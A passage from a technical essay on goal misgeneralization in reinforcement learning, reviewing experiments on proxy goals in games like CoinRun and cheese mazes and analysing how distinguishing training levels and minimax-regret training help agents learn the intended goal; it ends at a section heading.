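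*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post based on a discussion at a summer school, proposes that training by default selects the simplest goal that succeeds in the training levels. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so a search through the space of parameters is more likely to reach the surface. The post presents this as a guess and suggests experiments but does not report any. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

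The two ideas are compatible, because simple goals may often be the ones that a network learns first. At α = 0, the first goal that earns full reward also has a lasting advantage, because no later level penalizes the agent for pursuing it.

Chance also plays a part. To study it, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the yellow-line game with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible. This cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

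The same training procedure produced equally skilled agents with different goals. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, which looks like a preference for color over shape. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

This happens because the network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent could learn to find the line through either one. An agent relying on green would go for a green line, while one relying on red would see only the yellow gem. To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. An agent's preference between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

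Anyone who lists the features that a level generator always puts together may miss some. A person sees two features in a yellow line, its color and its shape, but the network could use at least three: red, green and shape. It often relied on either red or green, which a person would not think of as separate features.

The color channels don't explain all the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they can't explain this result.

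Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated efficiently. An experimenter who trained five or ten agents would almost certainly have missed this behavior.

Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, report consistent behavior across several seeds in each of their experiments. Both findings could hold if chance matters most when the tied features are about equally easy to learn, as red and green are on a black background. If one feature is much easier, the agent will learn it with nearly every seed.

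### Possible, but how likely?

The argument from α = 0 shows that a proxy-seeking policy can earn full reward, but not that training will produce one. A policy that seeks the intended goal also earns full reward, and training might just as well produce that one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their theorem concerns the possibility of goal misgeneralization and doesn't model inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues likewise call their two conditions "by no means sufficient".

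The argument doesn't rule out that extra levels change what a network learns easily, even if they don't change which goals earn full reward. For example, the coin detectors that Hilton and colleagues found in networks trained on many levels might make an agent more likely to adopt the coin as its goal. However, the critic trained on 100,000 levels gave the same estimates with and without a coin, so in that case many levels didn't make the coin matter. More levels could also strengthen the proxy, because an agent that plays well reaches the end more often.

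Agents learned wrong goals at α = 0 in several games and with two different sets of code. The failure rates can't be used to estimate how likely a wrong goal is in general, because the researchers set up the experiments to produce one. Langosco and colleagues designed theirs to demonstrate different kinds of goal misgeneralization, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six channels for the dish in their main experiments to get a clearer case of it.

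Even so, the number of levels does not reliably determine which goal the agent learns. At α = 0, that depends on the network, the training algorithm, the form of the observations and the seed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that, in the yellow-line maze, designers might need either more diverse environments or a different inductive bias. To choose the right bias, designers would have to know which features the network learns easily, and in that maze researchers discovered the role of the color channels only after training hundreds of agents. Designers don't need to know this if they include a distinguishing level, because an agent that pursues the proxy there loses reward, whatever made the proxy easy to learn.

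## The case that broad variety separates goals without aiming to

To add distinguishing levels on purpose, a designer has to guess which proxy the agent might learn, and people often guess wrong even in simple settings. Shah and colleagues collect examples from image classification. A program for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, a proxy few designers would have guessed. A program for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays was more likely to detect it in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

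Features that never change during training are even harder to think of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging what she wanted, and nobody would have noticed until she asked for a video call.

The argument for broad variety is that designers who vary the training levels enough don't have to guess which proxies an agent might learn instead of the goal. If the generator places the coin independently of everything else, getting the coin no longer reliably coincides with reaching the end of the level or the tall wall, or with running a certain distance or for a certain time. The designer only has to know that the coin is the goal. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data for this reason,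 though they say that anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity is a core difficulty.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes training a robot hand's controller in simulation with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which gradually widens the range of simulated conditions. It makes a bolder claim for variety, hypothesizing that a network with memory would learn to adjust its behavior while in use if it trained on more environments than it could memorize. Such an agent might detect that its usual proxy had stopped earning reward.

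### A maze with 122 places for the cheese

Suppose a maze has 122 squares where the cheese could lie, and one of them is the upper left corner. A generator that picks the square uniformly at random puts the cheese in the corner in 1 level out of 122, or 0.8%, which is about four levels in a training set of 500. The remaining levels are all distinguishing, except those where walls seal off the cheese, so α is close to 99% even if the designer never thought about corners.

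Suppose that the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and varies everything else. If the mouse takes one square and each of the other 120 is either a wall or open, there are 2¹²⁰ possible mazes, or about 10³⁶, for each starting position. The designer could also vary the colors and textures, but α would still be 0 because none of these levels would be distinguishing.

Moving the cheese multiplies the number of possible levels by only 122, which is tiny next to 10³⁶, but it raises α from 0 to nearly 1. As in the corridor game, the number of possible levels is a very poor predictor of whether a generator separates two goals.

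The cheese doesn't have to move far from the corner to separate the goals. If the generator picks a square at random from the 2×2 block at the corner, the cheese is away from the corner in three levels out of four. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed distinguishing levels into training, placing the cheese within blocks of different sizes, up to the whole 13×13 maze. Agents trained with domain randomization got low returns on levels where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the block size. They failed even when the block was the whole maze, so a narrow spread of positions can't be the only reason.

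### Longer episodes in Monster Gridworld

The best example of variety correcting a goal comes from Monster Gridworld, a game Shah and colleagues built on a 14×14 grid. Each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. Shields earn no points, but if a monster hits an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

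Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each length they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. The 25-step agents kept collecting extra shields after the monsters had gone, and they ate fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

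During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always on the grid, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when there are monsters. Later in the episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. Shields are then worthless, and an agent that keeps collecting them misses apples. Longer episodes included this stage, so they raised α even though each episode started with the same objects.

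The number of training episodes can't explain the improvement. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps. Exactly 3 billion steps would make 120 million episodes of 25 steps, but only 30 million of 100 steps. The agents that learned the intended goal had the 100-step episodes, so they would have trained on a quarter as many.

The 25-step agents fell between the two goals, since they ate some apples after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues point out that even short episodes contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because agents earned points for apples and never for shields. But that information made too little difference to the score.

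A designer might lengthen episodes for reasons unrelated to shields, so this is a fair example of variety that separates goals by accident. But it is a weak test of the general claim, because Shah and colleagues designed the game to show goal misgeneralization and knew the proxy when they chose the episode lengths. The 100-step agents had also practiced in the test situation, a grid without monsters.

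The agents had to reach that situation through their own skill, because the monsters disappear only when an agent uses its shields. In Tree Gridworld, another of the team's games, the agent lost a lot of reward while gaining this kind of experience. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The game never restarts. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the team set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

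### A partner that was always right

The agent that followed an "anti-expert" around the colored spheres is the best counterexample, because it had trained on an unusually varied set of worlds. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching a partner and repeat it after the partner had left. They used ADR to vary seven parameters of the game: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacles, the height and frequency of bumps in the ground, the partner's speed, and how often the partner vanished or returned. The table shows what varied during the analyzed agent's training.

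| Feature | In training |
|---|---|
| Positions, colors and order of the spheres | Random |
| World size | 20 to 26 meters on each side |
| Obstacles and terrain | From flat and nearly empty to bumpy and cluttered |
| Partner's speed | 9.0 to 13.7 |
| Chance that the partner vanishes or returns at each step | 2 to 40 in 1,800 |
| Random errors in the partner's movement | None |
| Partner's order of visits | Always correct |

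Two of the seven parameters concerned the partner, but neither affected whether the partner was right. The team estimated that a world of fixed size with three obstacles of each kind allows about 9 × 10²² different tasks, and training used a small sample of these. Following the partner would not have led the agent to the wrong sphere in any of the possible tasks.

The vanishing partner did separate one proxy from the goal, because an agent that only stays close to its partner has nothing to follow once the partner is gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained one version of the agent with a partner that never vanished, and it couldn't continue alone. The version trained with a vanishing partner remembered the route and carried on. But this training didn't separate remembering the partner's order from remembering the correct order, because the two orders were still the same.

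The agent followed its partner when the partner switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode. If the partner showed only a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. Random errors in the partner's movement were also new to the agent, but they did little harm. The agent could still work out and recall the route with up to 30% noise.

This agent met the conditions in OpenAI's hypothesis. It had memory, its training grew more varied, and its observations included its own past rewards. It learned a new order within each episode, but it didn't learn to check whether the partner was worth following, because that check would never have changed its score in training.

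ADR may even have strengthened the habit of following, because of how it decided when to widen the range of worlds. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent relied on its partner:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the partner's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, present for the first half, or absent. The measure is about 0 for an agent that doesn't need the partner, about 0.75 for one that follows but remembers nothing, and about 1 for one that follows and remembers perfectly. ADR widened the range of a parameter when the measure rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the measure fell below 0.75. It therefore kept the agent in worlds where relying on the partner helped.

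In an earlier experiment without ADR, the team trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres. The agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember, and eventually to find the order by trying spheres without its partner. With four spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in three. When ADR added variety by gradually enlarging the world, the agent kept relying on its partner and never reached the last stage. That suited Bhoopchand and colleagues, who wanted it to learn from others. It isn't clear how the independent agent would have reacted to an anti-expert.

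They find the agent's failure unsurprising, since it had met only near-perfect experts. They propose training with many kinds of partner, including unreliable ones and ones with other goals, and Shah and colleagues repeat this suggestion. This would add variety specifically to the one feature that had stayed fixed.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction in supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples. It describes two ways test data can differ from training data, called diversity shift and correlation shift. Both concern features that don't determine the correct label, such as the background of a photograph. Diversity shift comes from values of these features that appear only in the training data or only in the test data. Correlation shift comes from values that appear in both but go with different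 labels in each.

Let p be the probabilities in training and q those in the test, let z be a value of such a feature, and let y be a label. S is the set of values that appear on only one side, and T is the set that appear on both. The two shifts are

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over T, with the sum over all labels y.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two labels, and half of the images are red and half green in both training and the test. The color matches the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Diversity shift is 0, because the test has no new colors. For each color, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, so correlation shift is 0.8. If the test images were all blue instead, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

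In CoinRun, unfamiliar platforms and backgrounds are a diversity shift. Moving the coin is partly a correlation shift, because reaching the end of the level used to coincide with reward and no longer does. It is also partly a diversity shift, because the agent has never seen a coin in the middle of a level.

Ye and colleagues found that one shift or the other dominates most of the datasets researchers use for such tests. They also compared 15 methods for coping with new data against ordinary training. Most beat ordinary training on only one of the two groups of datasets or on neither, so success against unfamiliar inputs is poor evidence of success against a misleading correlation. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction to describe such tests.

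More data can help with correlation shift if it includes exceptions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color usually, but not always, matches the label. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy after the correlation changed, 13 percentage points below a model given the digits in gray. With 2,000 images, it reached 90%, and the gap was 3 points. A larger sample of these digits contains more images whose color doesn't match the label, whereas a larger set of levels at α = 0 adds no such exceptions.

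### Robots that learned the camera angle

Variety can also create a misleading correlation. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A network controls the robot, taking in camera images and a written instruction and outputting arm movements. Many such networks train on Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million demonstrations from separate collections.

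Xing and colleagues told three of these networks to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the collections. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another collection. The team attributes this to the data. Each collection has its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, so much of the robot's task can be predicted from how the scene looks.

They measure this with mutual information, the amount that one feature reveals about another. Let u be the task and v the camera angle. H is entropy, the amount of variety in a feature measured in bits, and I(u, v) is the mutual information. Their measure of correlation is 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)). For two equally large collections with no tasks or angles in common, and with tasks and angles independent within each collection, it equals

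4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of tasks and angles within the two collections. If each collection has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the correlation falls to one-third.

The mutual information is still one bit, because the camera angle still reveals which collection an example comes from, and so which four tasks are possible. But the angle no longer identifies a single task, so a network that ignores the instruction will usually choose the wrong one. The variety helped because tasks and angles varied independently within each collection.

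The team tested this with a simulated robot arm. They trained networks on two collections, each with its own camera angles and object positions, and then swapped the angles. A wider range of angles within each collection, or a smaller difference between the two, generally made the networks rely less on camera angle. In some cases it raised success from zero. Then they increased the number of angles from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own angle, so each angle identified the task. Success with the swapped angles dropped to zero for the network they tested.

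Xing and colleagues trained a network to control a real robot arm using demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, the network succeeded 20% of the time. Adding a small number of demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75%. The original objects still appeared from only one angle each, but the angle alone no longer determined the correct action. Adding artificial images of each original object from the other angle instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

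These networks imitated demonstrations instead of learning from rewards, and the real-world tests were small. Xing and colleagues also didn't identify which features the large networks rely on. Still, going from 2 to 10 angles increased both the variety and the misleading correlation, and the extra variety didn't protect the network from the stronger correlation.

### Changing what is easy to learn

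General variety can penalize a proxy only by raising α, but it might also affect the goal by changing what is easy to learn. Suppose that CoinRun gave the end wall a different appearance in every level, while the coin always looked the same. Reaching the wall would still earn full reward, so α would stay at 0. But the wall would be harder to recognize, and the network might learn to pursue the coin instead. The experiment with the cheese and the dish makes this plausible, since extra channels for the dish made agents more likely to pursue it even though the rewards stayed the same.

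The same effect could also favor the proxy. New platforms and backgrounds in CoinRun might make the coin harder to recognize without making it harder to keep moving right. A designer relying on this effect would again need to know which features the network learns easily.

A more hopeful possibility is that training on many misleading features makes a network harder to mislead with new ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this with two models that answer questions about images. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples in which a misleading feature suggested the wrong answer, then tested them on types of misleading feature left out of the training. The more types the models had trained on, the better they did on the new ones.

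This is the best evidence here that variety can protect against a proxy nobody has named, though the training examples separated the right answer from many other proxies. The training also made both models less accurate on ordinary questions, and the researchers suspect that the models learned new shortcuts for the misleading ones.

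## How many distinguishing levels are needed, and in what proportion

Once a generator produces some distinguishing levels, a designer can give the agent more of them by drawing more levels or by raising their share of the set (α). A set of 100,000 levels with α = 0.1% contains about 100 distinguishing levels, and so does a set of 1,000 with α = 10%. If the number of distinguishing levels (αN, where N is the size of the set) determines which goal the agent learns, the two sets should work about equally well, and generating more levels would help. If their share determines it, the second set should work far better, and enlarging the first would not help.

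### What more levels change

At α = 0.1%, a set of 500 levels has a 61% chance of containing no distinguishing level (0.999 to the power 500), a 30% chance of containing exactly one, and a 9% chance of containing more. Most agents trained on such sets would do no better than at α = 0. A larger N helps because it makes these rare levels more likely to appear in the set. A set of 100,000 levels from the same generator contains about 100 distinguishing levels, and the chance that it contains none is negligible.

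But rare levels remain a small part of the agent's practice. Suppose that training lasts 2 million episodes and the agent plays every level equally often. With 100,000 levels, it plays each one 20 times and spends about 2,000 episodes in distinguishing levels. With 500 levels, it plays each one 4,000 times, so it spends 4,000 episodes in distinguishing levels if the set contains one and zero if it contains none. The average over many such sets is still 2,000.

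The larger set spreads the same amount of practice over more distinguishing levels, which makes them harder to memorize. An agent with a single distinguishing level could learn to turn back at one crate in that level and keep running to the end in the other 499. It would earn full reward on its training set without learning to pursue the coin. With 100 distinguishing levels, it would have to memorize 100 exceptions or learn to go for the coin, which works in all of them.

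The cost of pursuing the proxy doesn't depend on N. If a proxy-seeking policy loses an average return of L in each distinguishing level, its average loss in training is αL. When returns run from 0 to 1, a policy at α = 0.1% gives up no more than a thousandth of the possible return, whether the generator supplies 500 levels or 100,000. (For a particular small set, the loss depends on how many distinguishing levels it happens to contain.)

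### What the share can guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a fully proxy-seeking policy can be within ε of the best average return whenever α, the share of distinguishing levels, is at most ε. If training usually ends 1% short of the best return, then ε = 0.01, and training can end at such a policy whenever α is at most 1%.

But the theorem doesn't make α > ε a safe zone. A bound in the other direction follows from the same arithmetic. Let L_d be a trained policy's average loss in distinguishing levels and L_n its average loss in the rest. If the policy is within ε of the best average return, then

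αL_d + (1 − α)L_n ≤ ε, and therefore L_d ≤ ε/α.

With ε = 0.01, a 1% share of distinguishing levels guarantees nothing, because the bound is 1 and no policy can lose more than that. At 2%, the agent can lose at most half of the return in distinguishing levels, at 10% a tenth, and at 50% a fiftieth. The guarantee tightens gradually as α rises, with no sudden change at α = ε.

The bound applies to the levels in the training set. Whether the agent also behaves well in new distinguishing levels depends on how many such levels it trained on and how varied they were.

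The share of distinguishing levels would hardly matter to an ideal reasoner. After seeing a single level where the coin was in the middle and the reward arrived when the character took it, the reasoner could rule out the idea that the game rewards reaching the end. A million further levels with the coin at the end would not weaken that conclusion. A reinforcement learning algorithm only adjusts the network a little after each batch of experience, and it keeps no record of what has been ruled out.

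When distinguishing levels are rare, many update cycles in the maze experiments may contain none. If each of the 256 copies of the game plays one level per cycle, 77% of cycles have no distinguishing level at α = 0.1%, compared with 8% at α = 1%. At α = 10%, a typical cycle has about 26 distinguishing levels.

Training on many levels isn't enough if αL is small. It was small in both the 3 million keys-and-chests levels and the 120 million short Monster Gridworld episodes, and neither corrected the agents' goals.

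### Different games, different thresholds

Two teams have directly varied the share of distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the training levels. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it in more of them helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. Two percent was the smallest nonzero share they tried, so CoinRun may need even less.

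Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried much smaller shares in their three gridworld games, using domain randomization. They scored each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly where the agents began to pursue the intended goal. The gridworld counts assume one level per copy per cycle.

| Game | Share that worked | Distinguishing levels at that share |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% (smallest tried above 0) | 2,000, each played many times |
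| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | 15,600 |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 156,000 |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | 312,500 |

The two cheese games make the cleanest comparison because both used the same algorithm, almost the same network and the same number of steps. At α = 1%, agents in both games met about 15,600 distinguishing levels, but they went for the cheese in the dish game and still went for the corner in the corner game. So no single threshold for the number or share of distinguishing levels will hold across games.

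The threshold for the dish also depends on the extra input channels that made the dish easier to detect.

Part of the difference between games may come from L, the reward lost by pursuing the proxy. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes to the wrong object gets nothing. In keys and chests, a detour to collect extra keys mostly delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 40 steps late reduces its value by only about 4%, so the same α creates a much weaker incentive there, unless the agent runs out of time.

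That doesn't explain the corner game, where an agent that stays in the corner also loses nearly everything. More likely, the agent lacks practice going anywhere else. At α = 0, every successful route it learns ends at the same square. Levels with the cheese elsewhere must teach it both to pursue the cheese and to reach the rest of the maze. In the dish game, the cheese and the dish appear in random places from the start, so the agent can already reach any square and only has to learn which object to follow.

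Some of the team's other results fit this explanation. They placed the cheese in each of 122 squares of one maze and recorded how well a trained agent did. As α rose, agents reached the cheese in more of these squares, though some had blind spots. The goal shifted gradually from "corner" to "cheese". These results cover only one agent per setting, and nobody has tested whether a lack of practice caused the failures. If it did, some of the failures in the corner game are partly failures of skill, at least by the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues.

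The 2% in CoinRun is harder to compare with the 10% in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, trained on color images instead of grids of symbols, and let agents replay a fixed set of levels. Any of these differences could change how quickly an agent stops pursuing a proxy.

The share of distinguishing levels can also be too high. At α = 1, the keys-and-chests agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, and they did worse on the ordinary levels, where keys are scarce. The agents in the two cheese games did not have this problem at α = 1. Replacing all the ordinary levels may remove situations that the agent still needs to practice.

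### How far the object has to move

Three other experiments varied how far the coin or cheese could move, and at first sight they disagree.

In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random in steps of 10% of the level's length, between a chosen starting point and the far end. Agents that trained with coins in only the rightmost 20% went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The result is an average over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

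The coin could be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. The team calls this mild diversity, and the range is small, but the coin was away from the end in about two-thirds of the levels, more than thirty times the 2% that Langosco and colleagues found so helpful. Even allowing for coins that an agent hits by accident, this experiment doesn't show that a few slightly displaced coins are enough.

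In their maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The share of levels with the cheese away from the exact corner can't explain this, because it is already 94% at size 4, assuming the region is a square block, the sizes are side lengths, and every position in it is equally likely. Enlarging the region also creates a new proxy. An agent that goes to the upper right part of the maze and looks for the cheese there earns full reward in every training level. So α is 94% for the proxy "reach the exact corner" but still 0 for the proxy "search this part of the maze". The share of distinguishing levels depends on which two goals are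 being compared, and raising it for one proxy may not raise it for a slightly broader one.

This problem may not have arisen in CoinRun because the view follows the character, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin near the start. The agent also has to run through the earlier part of every level. If it learned to take the coin on sight in the last fifth of the level, the same habit would work everywhere else. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout at once, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the image where it never appeared in training. Neither team tested this explanation.

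In the third experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that domain randomization failed at every region size. They moved the cheese only in the distinguishing levels and left it in the corner in the rest. When the region was the whole maze, the set-up matched their main corner experiment, where domain randomization worked with about 10% distinguishing levels. These runs therefore presumably used a smaller share.

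The results of the two maze experiments are therefore compatible. In the first, most levels placed the cheese away from the corner, but not far enough away until the region was large. In the second, the cheese could be anywhere, but too few levels placed it away from the corner. If this reading is right, enlarging the region helps only when the proportion of such levels is already high enough, and raising that proportion helps only against proxy goals that placements within the region can distinguish from the intended goal.

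### Whether longer training makes up for a low share

With domain randomization, longer training brings new levels, so the number of distinguishing levels rises while their proportion stays fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest to testing whether the number or the proportion matters when they extended training in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three seeds for each setting.

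At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, the agents did worse than most agents trained for 200 million steps with methods that seek out levels where the agent falls short.

The number of distinguishing levels in each run may explain this result more simply than their share does, so the result may not show that extra training can't make up for a low share. Assuming, as before, that each level takes 128 steps, the number of distinguishing levels is α times the number of training steps, divided by 128.

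| Share | Training steps | Distinguishing levels met | Goal in the dish game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 million | 156 | Dish |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Still largely the dish |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Dish |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Cheese |
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Cheese |

The longest run at 0.01% failed to correct the goal, but it met fewer distinguishing levels than the short run at 0.1%, which also failed. This result would be expected if the number of distinguishing levels determines which goal the agent learns. That number sorts these five cases better than the share does. Agents pursued the dish when they had met fewer than 1,600 distinguishing levels and the cheese when they had met more than 11,000, while runs at a 0.1% share produced both outcomes.

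This doesn't show that the number of distinguishing levels matters more than their share, because longer training also gives the optimizer more time, so ε may shrink. By the bound above, a smaller ε makes a given share more effective even if the agent meets no new kinds of level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret the improvement at 0.1% this way, as consistent with their theorem. Their runs can't separate the two effects, because extra training steps always came with extra levels.

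A simple model shows how count and share could both matter. Let w be the strength of an agent's preference for the cheese, and suppose that the agent goes for the cheese once w reaches 1. Each distinguishing level adds an amount a to w. Each other level removes a fraction b of w, perhaps because the dish is easier to detect and training there strengthens the habit of following it. The expected change per level is

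αa − (1 − α)bw.

If b is 0, w equals αan after n levels, so only the number of distinguishing levels, αn, matters. If b is above 0, w stops growing once it reaches αa/[(1 − α)b]. That ceiling depends on α, the share of distinguishing levels, and further training can't raise it.

With a = 0.001, b = 0.000001 and α = 1%, w reaches 1 after about 105,000 levels, and the agent switches goals. At α = 0.05%, w levels off at 0.5, so the agent never switches. If b were 0, it would switch after 2 million levels. The versions of the model with and without b behave almost identically early in training, so researchers can't use short runs to tell them apart.

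The diminishing returns at low shares could reflect a ceiling of this kind or slow progress. With three seeds per setting, it would be hard to tell which.

The same runs allow a more direct comparison, because the team evaluated its agents every 100 million steps. An agent at α = 0.01% has trained on about 780 distinguishing levels after 1,000 million steps, and an agent at α = 0.1% has trained on the same number after 100 million. If only the number of distinguishing levels mattered, the two agents should do about equally well on them. If the α = 0.01% agent did clearly worse, the extra 900 million steps of mostly ordinary levels would have done harm, or at least no good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these runs to compare training methods and don't discuss this pair. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, since an agent at 100 million steps may still be learning to get around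 the maze.

Raising the share of distinguishing levels takes less computing time than training for longer, even if the count turns out to matter rather than the share. A run of 200 million steps in the dish game took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, an agent training at α = 0.01% would need 15 billion steps, or about 50 hours, to encounter 11,700 distinguishing levels. At α = 1%, it would encounter them in half an hour. A designer can save this time only by knowing which levels are distinguishing or having some way to find them.

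## Finding distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that designers can separate a goal from a proxy they haven't thought of, contrary to the best argument for general variety. An agent that pursues a proxy earns less reward than it could in distinguishing levels and loses nothing in the others. A program that searches for levels with a large shortfall will therefore find distinguishing levels without a description of the proxy.

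Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. Only V, the return under the intended goal, appears in the formula. The table applies it to the three small mazes used earlier to define distinguishing levels, for a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there.

| Maze | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
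|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Cheese moved | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent's lack of skill also produces regret. Early in training, the agent falls short in almost every level, so the search mostly finds levels that the agent can't yet play. Distinguishing levels stand out only once the agent navigates well but still heads for the wrong place.

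Agents seem to pass through such a stage. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a gridworld with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went directly to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change, while the estimated complexity of the policy rose. The agent went through the corner-seeking stage even though roughly two-thirds of its levels were distinguishing. Elliott and colleagues did not search for high-regret levels, but a search during the corner-seeking stage would have found many.

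### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the share

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, minimax expected regret:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ).

Here Λ is any probability distribution over the possible levels, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret under it. An adversary, in practice another program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent looks for a policy that makes this maximum regret as small as possible.

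The team proves in its second theorem that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

In this setting a policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them. That policy has zero regret under every distribution, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. Any policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under every distribution. Since regret is the gap between the best return and the policy's return, the policy's return is always within ε of the best.

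This bound does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels. The bound for ordinary training was ε/α, which guarantees nothing at ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1%. A minimax-regret policy with the same ε loses at most 0.01. If the adversary is imperfect and finds levels whose regret is up to η below the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every distribution is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

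The proof is easy because the theorem assumes the hard part, an adversary that can find the worst levels or nearly the worst ones. The theorem also covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

The bound gets weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels have two doors with cheese behind one of them, the agent can't tell which, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. The best policy is to guess, which gives an average regret of about 0.5 however long the agent trains. An adversary that maximizes regret can keep choosing these levels as long as the agent's regret elsewhere is below 0.5, so an agent with a regret of 0.4 in every distinguishing level would never have to improve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound for this gap, which would be 0.5 in the example.

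*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness. Once the agent reaches its regret bound in all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall further. In the paper's experiments, learning stalled early under such an adversary but continued with ReMiDi, an algorithm the paper proposes for a stricter version of the objective.

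### Keeping high-regret levels and editing them

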